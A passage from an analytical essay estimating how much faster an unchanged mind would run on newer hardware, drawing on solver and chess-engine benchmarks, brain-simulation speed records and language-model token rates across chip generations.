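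Solver users gained far more than a factor of 20, because they also got new algorithms. To measure the gain from algorithms alone, Koch and colleagues took, for each problem, the best solver from around 2001 and the best from 2020, and ran both on the same modern machine. The newer software was about nine times faster for linear programming, and about 50 times faster for the harder variant in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Multiplying by the hardware factor of 20 gives total speedups of about 180 and 1,000. These figures understate the progress in software, since the old programs couldn't solve many of the newer problems in a reasonable time.

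In 2009, one very large linear program took 139 days to solve. About ten years later, a newer machine solved it in 16.5 hours, roughly 200 times faster. But the newer machine also ran newer code and had 88 cores and two terabytes of memory, whereas the 2009 run used eight threads and had to keep much of its data on disk. We can't work out from these two times how much faster the 2009 code would have run unchanged on the newer machine.

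In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) separated the effects of hardware and software by running three old solvers and three modern ones on both a 467 MHz Pentium III machine from 1999 and a Xeon machine from 2019. These programs solve the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to find true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true, or show that no such values exist. Each solver attempted 200 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem.

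| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 machine | Problems solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average the old solvers on the new machine solved 80 problems, and the new solvers on the old machine solved 94. If a problem counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers solved it, the teams tied at 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware in this field.

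However, the number of problems solved doesn't measure speed. The siege solver is the experiment's purest case of an unchanged program, because its source code seems to be lost and the researchers had to run the original binary. It solved two and a half times as many problems on the new machine, while Grasp solved only three more. The new machine must have run Grasp's instructions many times faster too, but the time a SAT solver needs can increase enormously from one problem to the next, so a machine 20 times faster may still not finish the next problem in 15 minutes. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the relative importance of hardware and algorithms, but it can't be used to calculate an annual rate of speedup.

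*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good consumer processors ran the engine about eight times faster in 2021 than in 2013, and eight times as much computing gave the old version 189 more points of Elo, the standard chess rating. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as the new one, which was rated 379 points higher on an independent list and 631 points higher in Stockfish's own tests. The post attributes 30 to 50% of progress in computer chess to computing power, depending on the rating gap used, and the rest to algorithms.

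But those rating gaps compare the two versions on similar hardware, so they come entirely from software, and the gain from faster hardware is additional. Counting doublings seems clearer. Software contributed a factor of 32, or five doublings, and hardware a factor of eight, or three doublings, so hardware's share is about 38%. Two of the three hardware doublings came from moving from four cores to sixteen, which leaves one doubling in speed per core over eight years, or about 9% a year. The games also took 30 seconds or less each, so the balance might differ in serious play.

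Counted in doublings, these results can be compared with Grace's 2013 analysis, cited by Brundage, which found that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. In the solver study, algorithms contributed about 73% as many doublings as hardware for ordinary linear programming and 130% for the whole-number variant. For Stockfish, the figure was about 170%.

There may be no single correct way to divide progress between hardware and software, because programmers write software for the machines of their time. MapleSat19 solved more problems than any other solver on the new machine but fewer than the other two modern solvers on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that strong tuning for modern hardware is partly responsible. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* makes the general point that estimates of software progress depend on the hardware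 used for the test. Some of what looks like better software is adaptation to larger machines, and an unchanged mind would also miss the gains from that adaptation.

The reverse experiment, running new software on old hardware, shows how much better software can do by itself. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, modern Stockfish could play at the world champion's level on a 1994 home computer, while IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level in 1997.

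### The rate for one train of thought

For a program that runs as one sequence of instructions, the textbook rates and the timing tests agree fairly well. Speed grew by 50 to 60% a year in the 1990s, more than doubling every two years, and has grown much more slowly since. The unchanged solver gained 16 to 18% a year over about two decades, but that period includes the last few fast years. The single-core chess figures, which start later, suggest 9 to 13%. A reasonable range for an unchanged sequential program is therefore 10 to 20% a year. The best guess for recent hardware is about 12%, which doubles speed about every six years.

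Programs that divide their work finely could gain more. If an upload ran on AI chips and memory bandwidth were its only bottleneck, its speed would have grown by about 19% a year on Epoch's long-run estimate, and by 49% a year between the A100 and Rubin, which is faster than doubling every two years. But the higher figure rests on manufacturers' specifications over a few generations, and slower growth in the connections between chips could keep an upload from getting the full gain. Bandwidth also doesn't measure latency, the time a single message takes to arrive. Latency has generally improved more slowly, and it matters most to a program whose parts must exchange results at every step. The solver and chess tests used ordinary processors, so they don't settle how much a brain-like program would gain.

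At 12% a year, an upload that starts at human speed would reach about s = 3.1 after ten years and do 19 subjective years of thinking in that time. If speed doubled every two years instead, it would reach s = 32 and do 89 subjective years of thinking. After twenty years, it would reach s = 9.6 at the slower rate and s = 1,024 at the faster one.

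## How fast brain simulations run

Neuroscientists run simulations of brain tissue that track every neuron and every signal between neurons. Unlike solvers and chess engines, which have little in common with a brain, these simulations are the closest thing yet to an upload's program. The standard measure of their speed is the real-time factor, which is computing time divided by simulated time. A simulation that takes ten seconds to produce one second of brain activity has a real-time factor of 10. Subjective speed, s, is the inverse, so an upload with a real-time factor of 0.5 would run at s = 2.

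### How a simulation advances

The simplest widely used model of a neuron is called "leaky integrate-and-fire". The neuron has a voltage, which incoming signals raise or lower and which leaks back towards a resting value between signals. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief signal called a spike through its synapses (its connections to other neurons), and its voltage resets. Each synapse has a weight, which sets how strongly a spike affects the receiving neuron, and a delay, which sets how long the spike takes to have that effect.

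A large simulation spreads its neurons over many processor cores and advances them all in short steps, often of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, divide the work into four phases:

1. Each core calculates the new voltage of each of its own neurons and notes which ones fired.
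2. The cores pack the identity numbers of the neurons that fired into short messages.
3. They send the messages to the cores that store those neurons' outgoing synapses.
4. The receiving cores look up the synapses and add each one's weight to the input of its target neuron, timed to take effect after the right delay.

Then the cycle starts again. No core can run far ahead of the others, because a spike from another core might change what its own neurons do next. The cores can work independently only for the length of the shortest delay between neurons, which in the standard benchmark is a single time step.

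At 0.1 milliseconds per step, one second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps. A computer that keeps pace with life has 100 microseconds for each. If the cores exchange spikes only after they finish computing, then roughly

real-time factor = (computing time of the busiest core + exchange time) / step length

Adding processors reduces the computing time, but it can increase the exchange time.

### Why more processors stop helping

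The benchmark is a cortical microcircuit model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It uses data from rats and cats to represent the tissue under one square millimetre of the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has 77,169 neurons, about a millionth as many as a human brain, and roughly 300 million synapses.

In an average step about 25 of these neurons fire. Each has about 3,880 outgoing synapses, so the computer must deliver about 96,000 spikes. Schöfmann's team used four Graphcore processors, AI chips that keep a small, fast memory beside every core. Together the chips run 35,328 threads (separate sequences of instructions), so each thread averages fewer than three deliveries. But the spikes don't spread evenly. The team estimates that the busiest thread has about 18 deliveries in a typical step, and the others have to wait for it.

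The microcircuit ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four processors, which is the current record, but at most 15.6 times faster than real time on eight. With eight processors, each core had half as many neurons to update, but updating was already the smallest part of the work, and the extra communication took more time than the extra cores saved.

Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, found a similar limit on ordinary server processors. One server with 128 cores reached a real-time factor of 0.67. Adding a second identical server lowered it to 0.53, so doubling the hardware increased the speed by only 26%. In one arrangement, going from 32 cores to 33 slowed the simulation down, because two cores then had to share a block of fast memory for the first time. Adding cores can also increase speed more than proportionally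 if they bring enough fast memory. In another arrangement, going from 32 cores to 64 more than doubled the speed.

For a small, simple model, then, Hanson's assumption that speed rises in proportion to hardware fails quite early.

### The microcircuit on successive machines

When Potjans and Diesmann published the model, one second of its activity took several minutes to compute. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects later results. The table lists the main ones and the 2026 record.

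| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Speed relative to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 0.05 |
| 2018 | 12 servers with Intel processors | 2.47 | 0.4 |
| 2018 | One Nvidia V100 graphics chip | 1.84 | 0.5 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2021 | One Nvidia Titan RTX graphics chip | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 2021 | Two servers with AMD processors | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 reconfigurable chips | 0.25 | 4 |
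| 2023 | One Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics chip | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 boards with reconfigurable chips | 0.05 | 20 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore processors | 0.044 | 22.7 |

Engineers at the University of Manchester built the SpiNNaker computer specifically to simulate neurons. Reconfigurable chips, or FPGAs, have circuits that engineers can rewire for a particular job.

These figures are averages over a whole run, which can hide delays. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), which reports the SpiNNaker result, distinguishes a simulator that keeps up with real time on average from one that finishes every step on time. The second is harder because the network's activity oscillates, so some steps have far more spikes than others. Late steps could matter more to an upload holding a conversation or controlling a robot than to one working alone on a proof, which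 would need only the average speed.

Between 2018 and 2026, the best speed rose about 42-fold, or roughly 59% a year on average, but progress was very uneven. Going from 4 to 20 times biological speed took about a year, and the next three years added only about 11%.

### Hardware or better code

The neurons and their wiring stayed the same throughout, but the simulation programs changed. The 59% reflects changes in both hardware and code, so it overestimates what an unchanged upload would have gained. Senk and colleagues say they can't tell how much each contributed for the general-purpose simulators, because both changed with each new result.

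The obvious test is to run old simulation code on a new machine, but this is difficult. Senk's team reports that even versions of the widely used simulator NEST from a few years ago are hard to run on recent hardware. An upload's operators might well have the same trouble moving it to new hardware without changing its code.

A few comparisons in the table do help to separate the two:

- SpiNNaker became 20 times faster in a year on the same type of chip. The 2019 team used twice as many boards, but Senk and colleagues attribute the improvement to software that made better use of the hardware.

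- The IBM machine and neuroAIx both used chips from the same manufacturing generation, yet neuroAIx was five times faster with about a tenth as many chips. Its engineers built dedicated circuits for routing spikes. This was a hardware improvement, but it did not depend on smaller transistors.

- The 2026 record came from chips that Graphcore had announced in 2022. Schöfmann's team got it by finding a better way to divide the synapses among the cores.

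- The three results on Nvidia chips all used the same simulator, GeNN, in successive versions. It ran 2.6 times faster on the Titan RTX than on the V100, although both chips came from the same manufacturing generation, so some of that gain probably came from better code. It ran another 2.6 times faster on the RTX 4090.

The last comparison gives a rough growth rate for hardware. Nvidia released the Titan RTX and the RTX 4090 about four years apart, so the factor of 2.6 works out to about 27% a year. If GeNN's code also improved in that time, the hardware contributed less. The figure rests on one pair of chips, but it falls between the 12% a year estimated for sequential programs and the 36% a year growth in peak arithmetic on AI chips. That seems about right for a program that divides its work finely but still has to wait at every step.

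Kurth's team puts the speedup on ordinary server processors since 2018 at tenfold, due to both newer code and newer machines. That figure depends on which runs one compares. The fastest 2021 run, on two servers, was only 4.7 times as fast as the fastest 2018 run, on twelve.

There is also some evidence that simulation speed depends heavily on transistor size. Senk and colleagues argue that if manufacturers halve the width of a transistor, four times as many fit on a chip, and a simulator that can use them all should run four times faster. Results on ordinary processors and graphics chips follow that pattern fairly well. But newer chips usually ran newer code, so the speedup may not have come from hardware alone.

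### How much faster the microcircuit could run

Neuroscientists would like to run the microcircuit 100 times faster than real time, mainly to study learning, which takes place over hours and days. Each simulation step would then have to finish in one microsecond. A message on an older InfiniBand network, a type common in supercomputers, takes about five microseconds to arrive. On a modern one it takes about half a microsecond, which would use up half the time available for each step.

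Graphics chips also take time to start each piece of work. This took at least 2.5 microseconds on a machine that Senk and colleagues cite, and GeNN starts four pieces of work per step. Those starts take at least ten microseconds per step, so GeNN could not run the microcircuit much faster than ten times real time, however fast the chip did its arithmetic. Senk and colleagues think that ordinary processors and graphics chips will struggle to exceed that speed without much better algorithms, but that specialized machines could plausibly reach 100 times real time.

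BrainScaleS, a far faster existing design from Heidelberg University, gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, whose voltage rises and falls like the real cell's but 10,000 times as fast. So far only a scaled-down version of the microcircuit fits on it. Schöfmann's team calculates that the full model would need more than 2,000 of the newer BrainScaleS-2 chips, because each holds only about 131,000 synapses. These chips also limit how many connections a neuron can have. Moving an upload onto such a machine would be more like rebuilding the mind in a different form than copying a program to a faster computer, and the result would have to be checked.

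### The largest simulations

The microcircuit is fast partly because it is small. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with 86 connected regions, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its neurons are much more detailed than the microcircuit's, since each is a branching tree of compartments with their own voltages. According to a blog summary, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds.

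*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that ran on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and had as many neurons as a human brain. The Digital Brain, a 2024 model, had the same number of neurons but about half as many synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics chips.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical microcircuit (2026) | 77,169 | 300 million | 4 Graphcore processors | 0.044 |
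| Mouse cortex (2025) | About 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | About 32 |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion, simple | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

Feng and colleagues report that the main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but not how much brain time it simulated, so their results can't be used to work out how fast an upload of that size would run. They did find that going from 4,608 nodes to 18,432 made the whole-brain simulation about 3.8 times faster, close to the ideal factor of four. A model with half as many neurons scaled equally well up to 9,216 nodes, but doubling the nodes again made it only about 1.5 times faster.

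So adding processors can still increase the serial speed of large simulations. Each LineShine core simulated about 7,700 neurons, compared with 13 per core on the Graphcore chips, so computing took up much more of each step. Signals between distant brain regions also take time to arrive. The average delay in CerebroSim is about 76 steps, and the program uses that time to send messages in the background while the cores continue computing. The microcircuit has almost no such spare time. A human-sized upload would have plenty, at least until it was spread over so many processors that each had little left to compute.

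Faster chips would not necessarily help as much as their specifications suggest. CerebroSim's messages average only 357 bytes, but network links work best with several thousand bytes at a time. Sent alone, a message that small would use about 4% of a link's bandwidth, so CerebroSim bundles messages together. The run also sustained only 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of its nodes' peak, because delivering spikes depends mainly on memory.

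Combining CerebroSim's size with the microcircuit's speed in an upload would be difficult with current chips. The Graphcore record depended on fitting every synapse into on-chip memory. Storing 100 trillion synapses this way would take more than a million of those chips, and spikes would have to travel much farther between them. Zanichelli and colleagues call for new computer designs to overcome these memory and communication bottlenecks. Smaller brains are much easier to simulate, and the same researchers report that a single graphics chip can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's.

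### What more detail would cost

None of these models is an upload. Researchers accept a run of the microcircuit as correct if its statistics, such as how often neurons fire and how closely their firing is correlated, match those of a reference run. Individual synaptic weights matter little by this standard. Senk and colleagues cite a study in which the correlations stayed the same after researchers replaced the weights with averages. An upload's weights would presumably hold a person's memories and skills, so researchers could not replace them with averages.

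CerebroSim takes a similar shortcut. It can save memory by regenerating synapses from random-number seeds as needed instead of storing them. This works because the model's wiring is random within limits set by brain scans, and because its synapses never change. An upload's synapses would have to match the original brain's, and they would have to keep changing for it to learn. Learning adds computation to each step. Most current models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole groups of neurons behave.

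How much all this would add depends on how much biological detail an upload needs. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain at several levels of detail, and projected when a million dollars would first buy it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives their figures for the three levels that participants in their workshop considered most plausible.

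| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year, if prices follow the supercomputer trend | Year, if prices follow the ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemistry within each neuron as well | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The earliest of these dates proved much too optimistic. Frontier, in the United States, officially became the first supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations per second in 2022, and it cost several hundred million dollars. Operation counts also leave out memory and communication, which now limit simulations. The nodes that ran CerebroSim have a combined peak of about 2 × 10^18 operations per second, twice the roadmap's figure for simple neurons, but the program could use only a small part of it.

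The differences between the levels are more useful than the dates. In his later model for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg followed the workshop's consensus and assumed that an upload would most likely need about the middle level or somewhat more. The middle level takes 10,000 times as much computing per simulated second as a network of simple neurons. If running time rose in proportion, a simple-neuron simulation that ran 22.7 times faster than life would run about 440 times slower than life at the middle level on the same machine.

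Energy use would rise too, and it is already high for simple neurons. The Graphcore chips used about 13 billionths of a joule to deliver one spike through one synapse. At that energy per spike, 100 trillion synapses as active as the microcircuit's would draw about 4 megawatts at natural speed, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. Running them 20 times faster would take 20 times as much power.

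Extra processors could make up for some of the slowdown, because detailed neurons give each core more to compute between exchanges of data. It might take many processors, though. Fugaku has 48 computing cores per node, so each core in the mouse cortex simulation had only one or two neurons to simulate, and the model still ran 32 times slower than a living mouse. Waiting for faster chips to make up a factor of 10,000 would take nearly forty years if they sped up an unchanged simulation by 27% a year.

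## How fast language models run on successive chips

Brain simulation code changed with almost every new machine, so it is hard to say how much of the speedup came from hardware. Language models are easier to hold fixed, because a trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, that a company can run on successive generations of chips. These models are also the closest thing yet to an AGI, so they offer the nearest test of how much one would gain from new hardware.

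### One token at a time

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The computer passes the text so far through the model's layers, multiplying by the weights in each, to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Normally it can't start on a token until it has chosen the previous one, so writing is serial, like an upload's steps.

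A large model's weights don't fit on an ordinary processor. They sit in memory chips beside it, and the processor has to read them in again for every token. This sets a minimum:

time per token ≥ bytes of weights read / memory bandwidth

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 GB. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, reads its memory at up to 3.35 terabytes per second. Reading them all for each token takes at least 21 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 48 tokens a second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about two years newer, read 8 terabytes per second, which cuts the time to about 9 milliseconds and raises the limit to 114 tokens a second. The model runs 2.4 times faster with no change to its weights.

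On small devices, dividing memory bandwidth by the size of the model gives a good estimate of its maximum speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies this method to a phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second from memory and runs a model with 8 billion weights of half a byte each, or 4 gigabytes in total. The limit is about 19 tokens a second, within the range that current top phones achieve.

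For large models in data centers, the example leaves out a good deal:

- The processor also has to read stored results for every earlier token in the conversation. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates that for Mistral Large 2, a model with 244 GB of weights, a conversation of 100,000 tokens adds 36 GB of reading per token.

- Some models use only part of their weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion weights but uses 5.1 billion at a time, according to MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs AI speed tests.

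- Real chips don't reach their quoted bandwidth. Erdil assumes 75% for the H100. If both chips fall short by the same fraction, the 2.4-fold speedup still holds.

- The example has one chip and one user, whereas providers normally split a large model over several chips and serve many people at once.

### Sharing the weights among many users

Reading 70 GB to write a single token for a single person is very wasteful. While the processor has a weight to hand, it can use it for other people's tokens too, which is called batching. Erdil puts the simplest case in a formula:

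time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights / bandwidth) and (2 × weights × users / operations per second)

The 2 is there because each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per user. On an H100, the two quantities are equal at about 300 users. Up to that number, extra users don't slow anybody down. The chip in the example would write about 14,000 tokens a second in total, and each user would still get 48. (A single H100 would run out of memory for the conversations long before that, which is one reason to use several chips.)

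Providers have to choose between speed and cost for reasons this formula leaves out. Users share the model's weights, but the chips must read each user's conversation from memory separately. For Mistral Large 2 with 100,000 tokens per conversation, the chips read more data for the conversations than for the weights once there are more than about seven users. Chips that work together must also exchange more data as the batch grows.

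Models that use only some of their weights for each token lose speed in another way when they serve many users at once. Suppose each token needs 1/32 of these weights, chosen roughly at random. One user's token requires little reading, but a batch of 100 users needs about 96% of the weights, so every user waits while the chip reads nearly all of them.

Providers can therefore offer the same model at more than one speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes running the same model with "a faster inference configuration" that generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens a second. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's standard speed as 68.2 tokens a second, so Fast mode would raise it to as much as about 170. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Fast mode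 cost up to six times the standard price at launch. Anthropic's documentation doesn't explain the configuration, but smaller batches are probably part of it. The speedup didn't require a better chip, though each chip presumably served fewer people.

### Why more chips stop helping

Splitting a model over several chips lets them read different parts of it at the same time. But each chip then has only part of the result of a multiplication, and the chips have to add their parts together before the next multiplication can start. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer. A typical model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, so it needs 320 exchanges per token.

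In his simpler model, an exchange among *n* chips takes about 2 × (√*n* − 1) microseconds, because more chips means more hops for the data. With that figure, the time per token is roughly

320 × 2 microseconds × (√n − 1) + bytes of weights / (n × bandwidth)

The second term shrinks as the provider adds chips, but the first one grows. For the 70 GB model, the formula gives these limits:

| Chips | Tokens per second at 3.35 TB/s per chip | Tokens per second at 8 TB/s per chip | Gain from the newer chip |
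|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 114 | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 171 | 354 | 2.1-fold |
| 16 | 310 | 405 | 1.3-fold |
| 64 | 208 | 217 | 1.04-fold |

The model runs slower on 64 chips than on 16. The table also shows that the newer chip's 2.4-fold speedup mostly disappears once a provider has split the model across chips for speed. With the best number of chips (about 16 of the old or 9 of the new), the speed rises from 310 to 444 tokens a second, a gain of only 43%.

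Erdil's full model includes further delays, such as the time to start each exchange and each piece of arithmetic. He used it to estimate that Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, could reach at most 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 (2017), 132 on the A100 (2020) and 152 on the H100 (2022). Memory bandwidth per chip rose 3.7-fold over those five years, but Llama's estimated top speed rose by only 45%, or about 8% a year. At a fixed cost per token, each new generation brought around 25% more speed.

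That is slower than the 12% a year estimated earlier for ordinary sequential programs, which is surprising for a program that divides its work so finely. But these speeds are calculated, not measured, and they depend heavily on the exchange delays. In *LIMINAL* (2025), another theoretical model, systems with a newer type of memory reach about 750 tokens a second per user on Llama 405B, compared with Erdil's figure of 122 for a model of that size on the H100. The newer memory explains some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from assuming faster communication between chips.

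The two also disagree about how much extra memory bandwidth speeds up a model. Erdil expects a doubling to cut the time per token by 20% or less in short conversations, so quadrupling it would make a model at most about 1.6 times as fast. *LIMINAL* estimates that quadrupling it would make a model about three times as fast. But its figures are for conversations of 128,000 tokens, and Erdil agrees that bandwidth matters more in long conversations.

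### Measured speeds

The best-known measurements of the same model on different chips come from MLPerf, a set of tests run by MLCommons. Its results for language models are usually totals for a whole system, which reveal little about the speed of one train of thought. According to Red Hat, the standard server test for gpt-oss-120B requires nearly every token to arrive within 80 milliseconds of the last. A system could therefore set a record for total output while giving each user only 12.5 tokens a second.

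Total output per chip has grown very quickly. On DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, Nvidia reported 1,253 tokens a second per chip for its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 5,842 for Blackwell Ultra in September 2025. That is a 4.7-fold increase, although MLCommons had not verified the Hopper result. In April 2026, The Decoder reported that 288 Blackwell Ultra chips together reached about 2.49 million tokens a second on the same model, or roughly 8,650 each. Output from the same type of chip had therefore risen by almost half in about seven months. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page attributes gains of up to 2.7-fold between those two rounds of tests to software alone.

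The next generation, Vera Rubin, entered the tests in September 2026. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports Nvidia's claim that it is 2.5 to 3.7 times faster than Blackwell Ultra, and adds that each chip draws 2,300 watts, up from 1,400.

Chips that keep the weights on the processor itself give a single user much larger speed gains. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second. This is up to 14 times faster than the standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. The chips come from Cerebras (2026), which makes each one from an entire silicon wafer. According to the company, the model has the same weights, number format and reasoning settings as on the standard service, and only the hardware differs.

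A Cerebras wafer holds 44 GB of memory beside its 900,000 cores. GPT-5.6 Sol is too big for one wafer, so engineers split its layers across several, and only intermediate results pass between wafers. This avoids most of the exchanges that slow down an ordinary cluster. Cerebras announced this chip in 2024, so the speedup comes from a different design rather than two more years of progress in chipmaking.

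An older pair of figures supports this. Erdil found that the fastest provider using Nvidia chips in 2024 served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second. Willison (2026) recalls that in October 2024 he showed a demonstration of Cerebras running the closely related Llama 3.1 70B at 2,000 tokens a second. That is about 13 times as fast, though differences in software may account for some of the gap.

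Nvidia now sells a chip of this kind too, based on technology it licensed from the startup Groq. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured it at 3,431 tokens a second on Google's Gemma 4 31B, against 870 for the next-fastest public service. The comparison overstates the new chip's advantage, because the chip handled one request at a time while the other services shared their machines among many customers.

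A full rack of 256 Groq chips can read 40,000 terabytes per second from memory. If the rack could use all of that bandwidth to write one token at a time, a model with 31 GB of weights could write more than a million tokens a second. The measured speed is less than 1% of that. With memory this fast, delays in passing results between layers and between chips probably limit the speed, so even faster memory might not make one user's output much faster.

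This design limits each Groq chip to about half a gigabyte of memory, so Gemma needs around 62 chips, and a very large model would need more than a thousand. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) that graphics chips still deliver the most cost-effective tokens for broad use.

Moving to a wafer gives a one-time speedup, so later gains depend on how fast wafers improve. A Cerebras engineer told the Hot Chips conference that the company's new system, the CS-4, generates tokens twice as fast as the previous one. The two systems are about two and a half years apart, which implies a gain of roughly 32% a year. This figure rests on one manufacturer's claim about one generation, but it is close to the 27% a year that graphics chips gained when running the brain simulation.

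Finishing a job also takes more than writing tokens. In Cerebras's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a set of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times faster on the wafers, and difficult exam questions 6.9 times faster. If it wrote tokens 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's formula implies that about 12% of the original time on the office tasks was spent on other work, such as running other programs. In that case, no chip could make those tasks more than about nine times faster.

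### Speed from software and smaller models

Several other methods make the tokens come faster on the same chip, and they differ in whether the mind stays the same.

Speculative decoding lets a large language model generate several tokens at a time, even though each token depends on the ones before it. A small, fast model drafts the tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The algorithm accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on how likely each model was to choose it. At the first rejection, it replaces the rejected token with one drawn from a corrected distribution and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts 80% of the tokens it checks, a draft of four yields about three tokens per pass on average.

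The method produces any given text with exactly the same probability as the large model would alone. In that sense, the same mind is running faster because of better software. Erdil estimates that the method about doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a slightly higher cost per token.

Storing each weight in fewer bits also speeds up the model, because the chip has less data to read. By Erdil's estimates, an efficient setup for Llama 3 70B writes 83 tokens a second with 16-bit weights, 99 with 8-bit weights and 122 with 4-bit weights. However, rounding the weights changes the model slightly.

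OpenAI's Codex-Spark, a programming model released in February 2026, writes more than 1,000 tokens a second. Edwards cites reports that it is about 15 times faster than its predecessor. But it is smaller than GPT-5.3-Codex and also runs on Cerebras wafers, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the speedup comes from the hardware. The speedup isn't evidence of how much faster an unchanged mind would run on new hardware, because Codex-Spark is a different and less capable model.

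While preparing it, OpenAI found that the model accounted for only part of the delay. Its engineers cut the overhead of each round trip between the user's computer and the server by 80% and halved the time before the first token appears. These improvements apply to all of OpenAI's models.

### Comparing tokens with thoughts

An English token is about three-quarters of a word, so 50 tokens a second is roughly 2,250 words a minute. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so the model is about 15 times faster than speech at that rate and about 225 times faster at 750 tokens a second. Amodei's estimate that a powerful AI could work at 10 to 100 times human speed is in roughly the same range.

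But speech is a poor measure of thought, because people solve many problems without putting them into words. A skilled chess player may immediately see a good move that a language model reaches only after pages of written reasoning. For each token, the model also does a lot of computing that never appears in the text. There is no known way to convert a number of tokens into an equivalent amount of human thought.

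Timing the person and the model on the same task makes more sense. Suppose a job takes a person an hour and a model completes it equally well after writing 30,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second the model needs ten minutes, so s = 6. At 750 tokens a second it needs 40 seconds, so s = 90. If the model tries many dead ends and has to write 300,000 tokens instead, s falls to 9 at the higher speed and 0.6 at the lower one, so a model can write far faster than anyone talks and still take longer than a person to do some kinds of work.

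A model also reads much faster than it writes, because it doesn't have to choose the tokens of a document it is reading and can process them all in parallel. Its speed advantage over a person will therefore be greater in reading through old contracts than in working through a long chain of reasoning.

### What providers do with better chips

Providers can use new hardware to run larger models instead of running the same models faster. Erdil finds that a model's top speed falls roughly with the square root of its size, so a model with four times as many weights generates text about half as fast. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. If new chips run models 25% faster, making the next model about 1.6 times as large cancels the gain.

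Newer models are often no faster than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 68.2 tokens a second in February 2026, while *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for its successor, Claude Opus 5. The cause of the difference is uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models and speeds vary with how busy the servers are. An AGI's developer could well do the same, making each system more capable but about as fast as the last.

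Longer reasoning also offsets gains in speed. Nvidia notes that models generate far more tokens per question now that they reason in several steps. If a chip doubles a model's writing speed and the developer trains the next model to write five times as much before it answers, people will wait two and a half times as long, even though the model's train of thought advances faster.

Newer chips usually increase how many users a system can serve more than how fast it responds to each one. In November 2026, ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, a Russian report on a newer MLPerf test, gave preliminary results for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. Vera Rubin produced more than ten times as many tokens per watt as Blackwell Ultra while responding to each user at the same speed. Similarly, Cerebras says that its CS-4 has ten times the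 token capacity of its previous system but only twice the speed.

Anthropic recommends fast mode for interactive work, where a person is waiting, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. An AGI's owner would face the same choice, and under that guidance a system left to work by itself for weeks would run at the slower setting.

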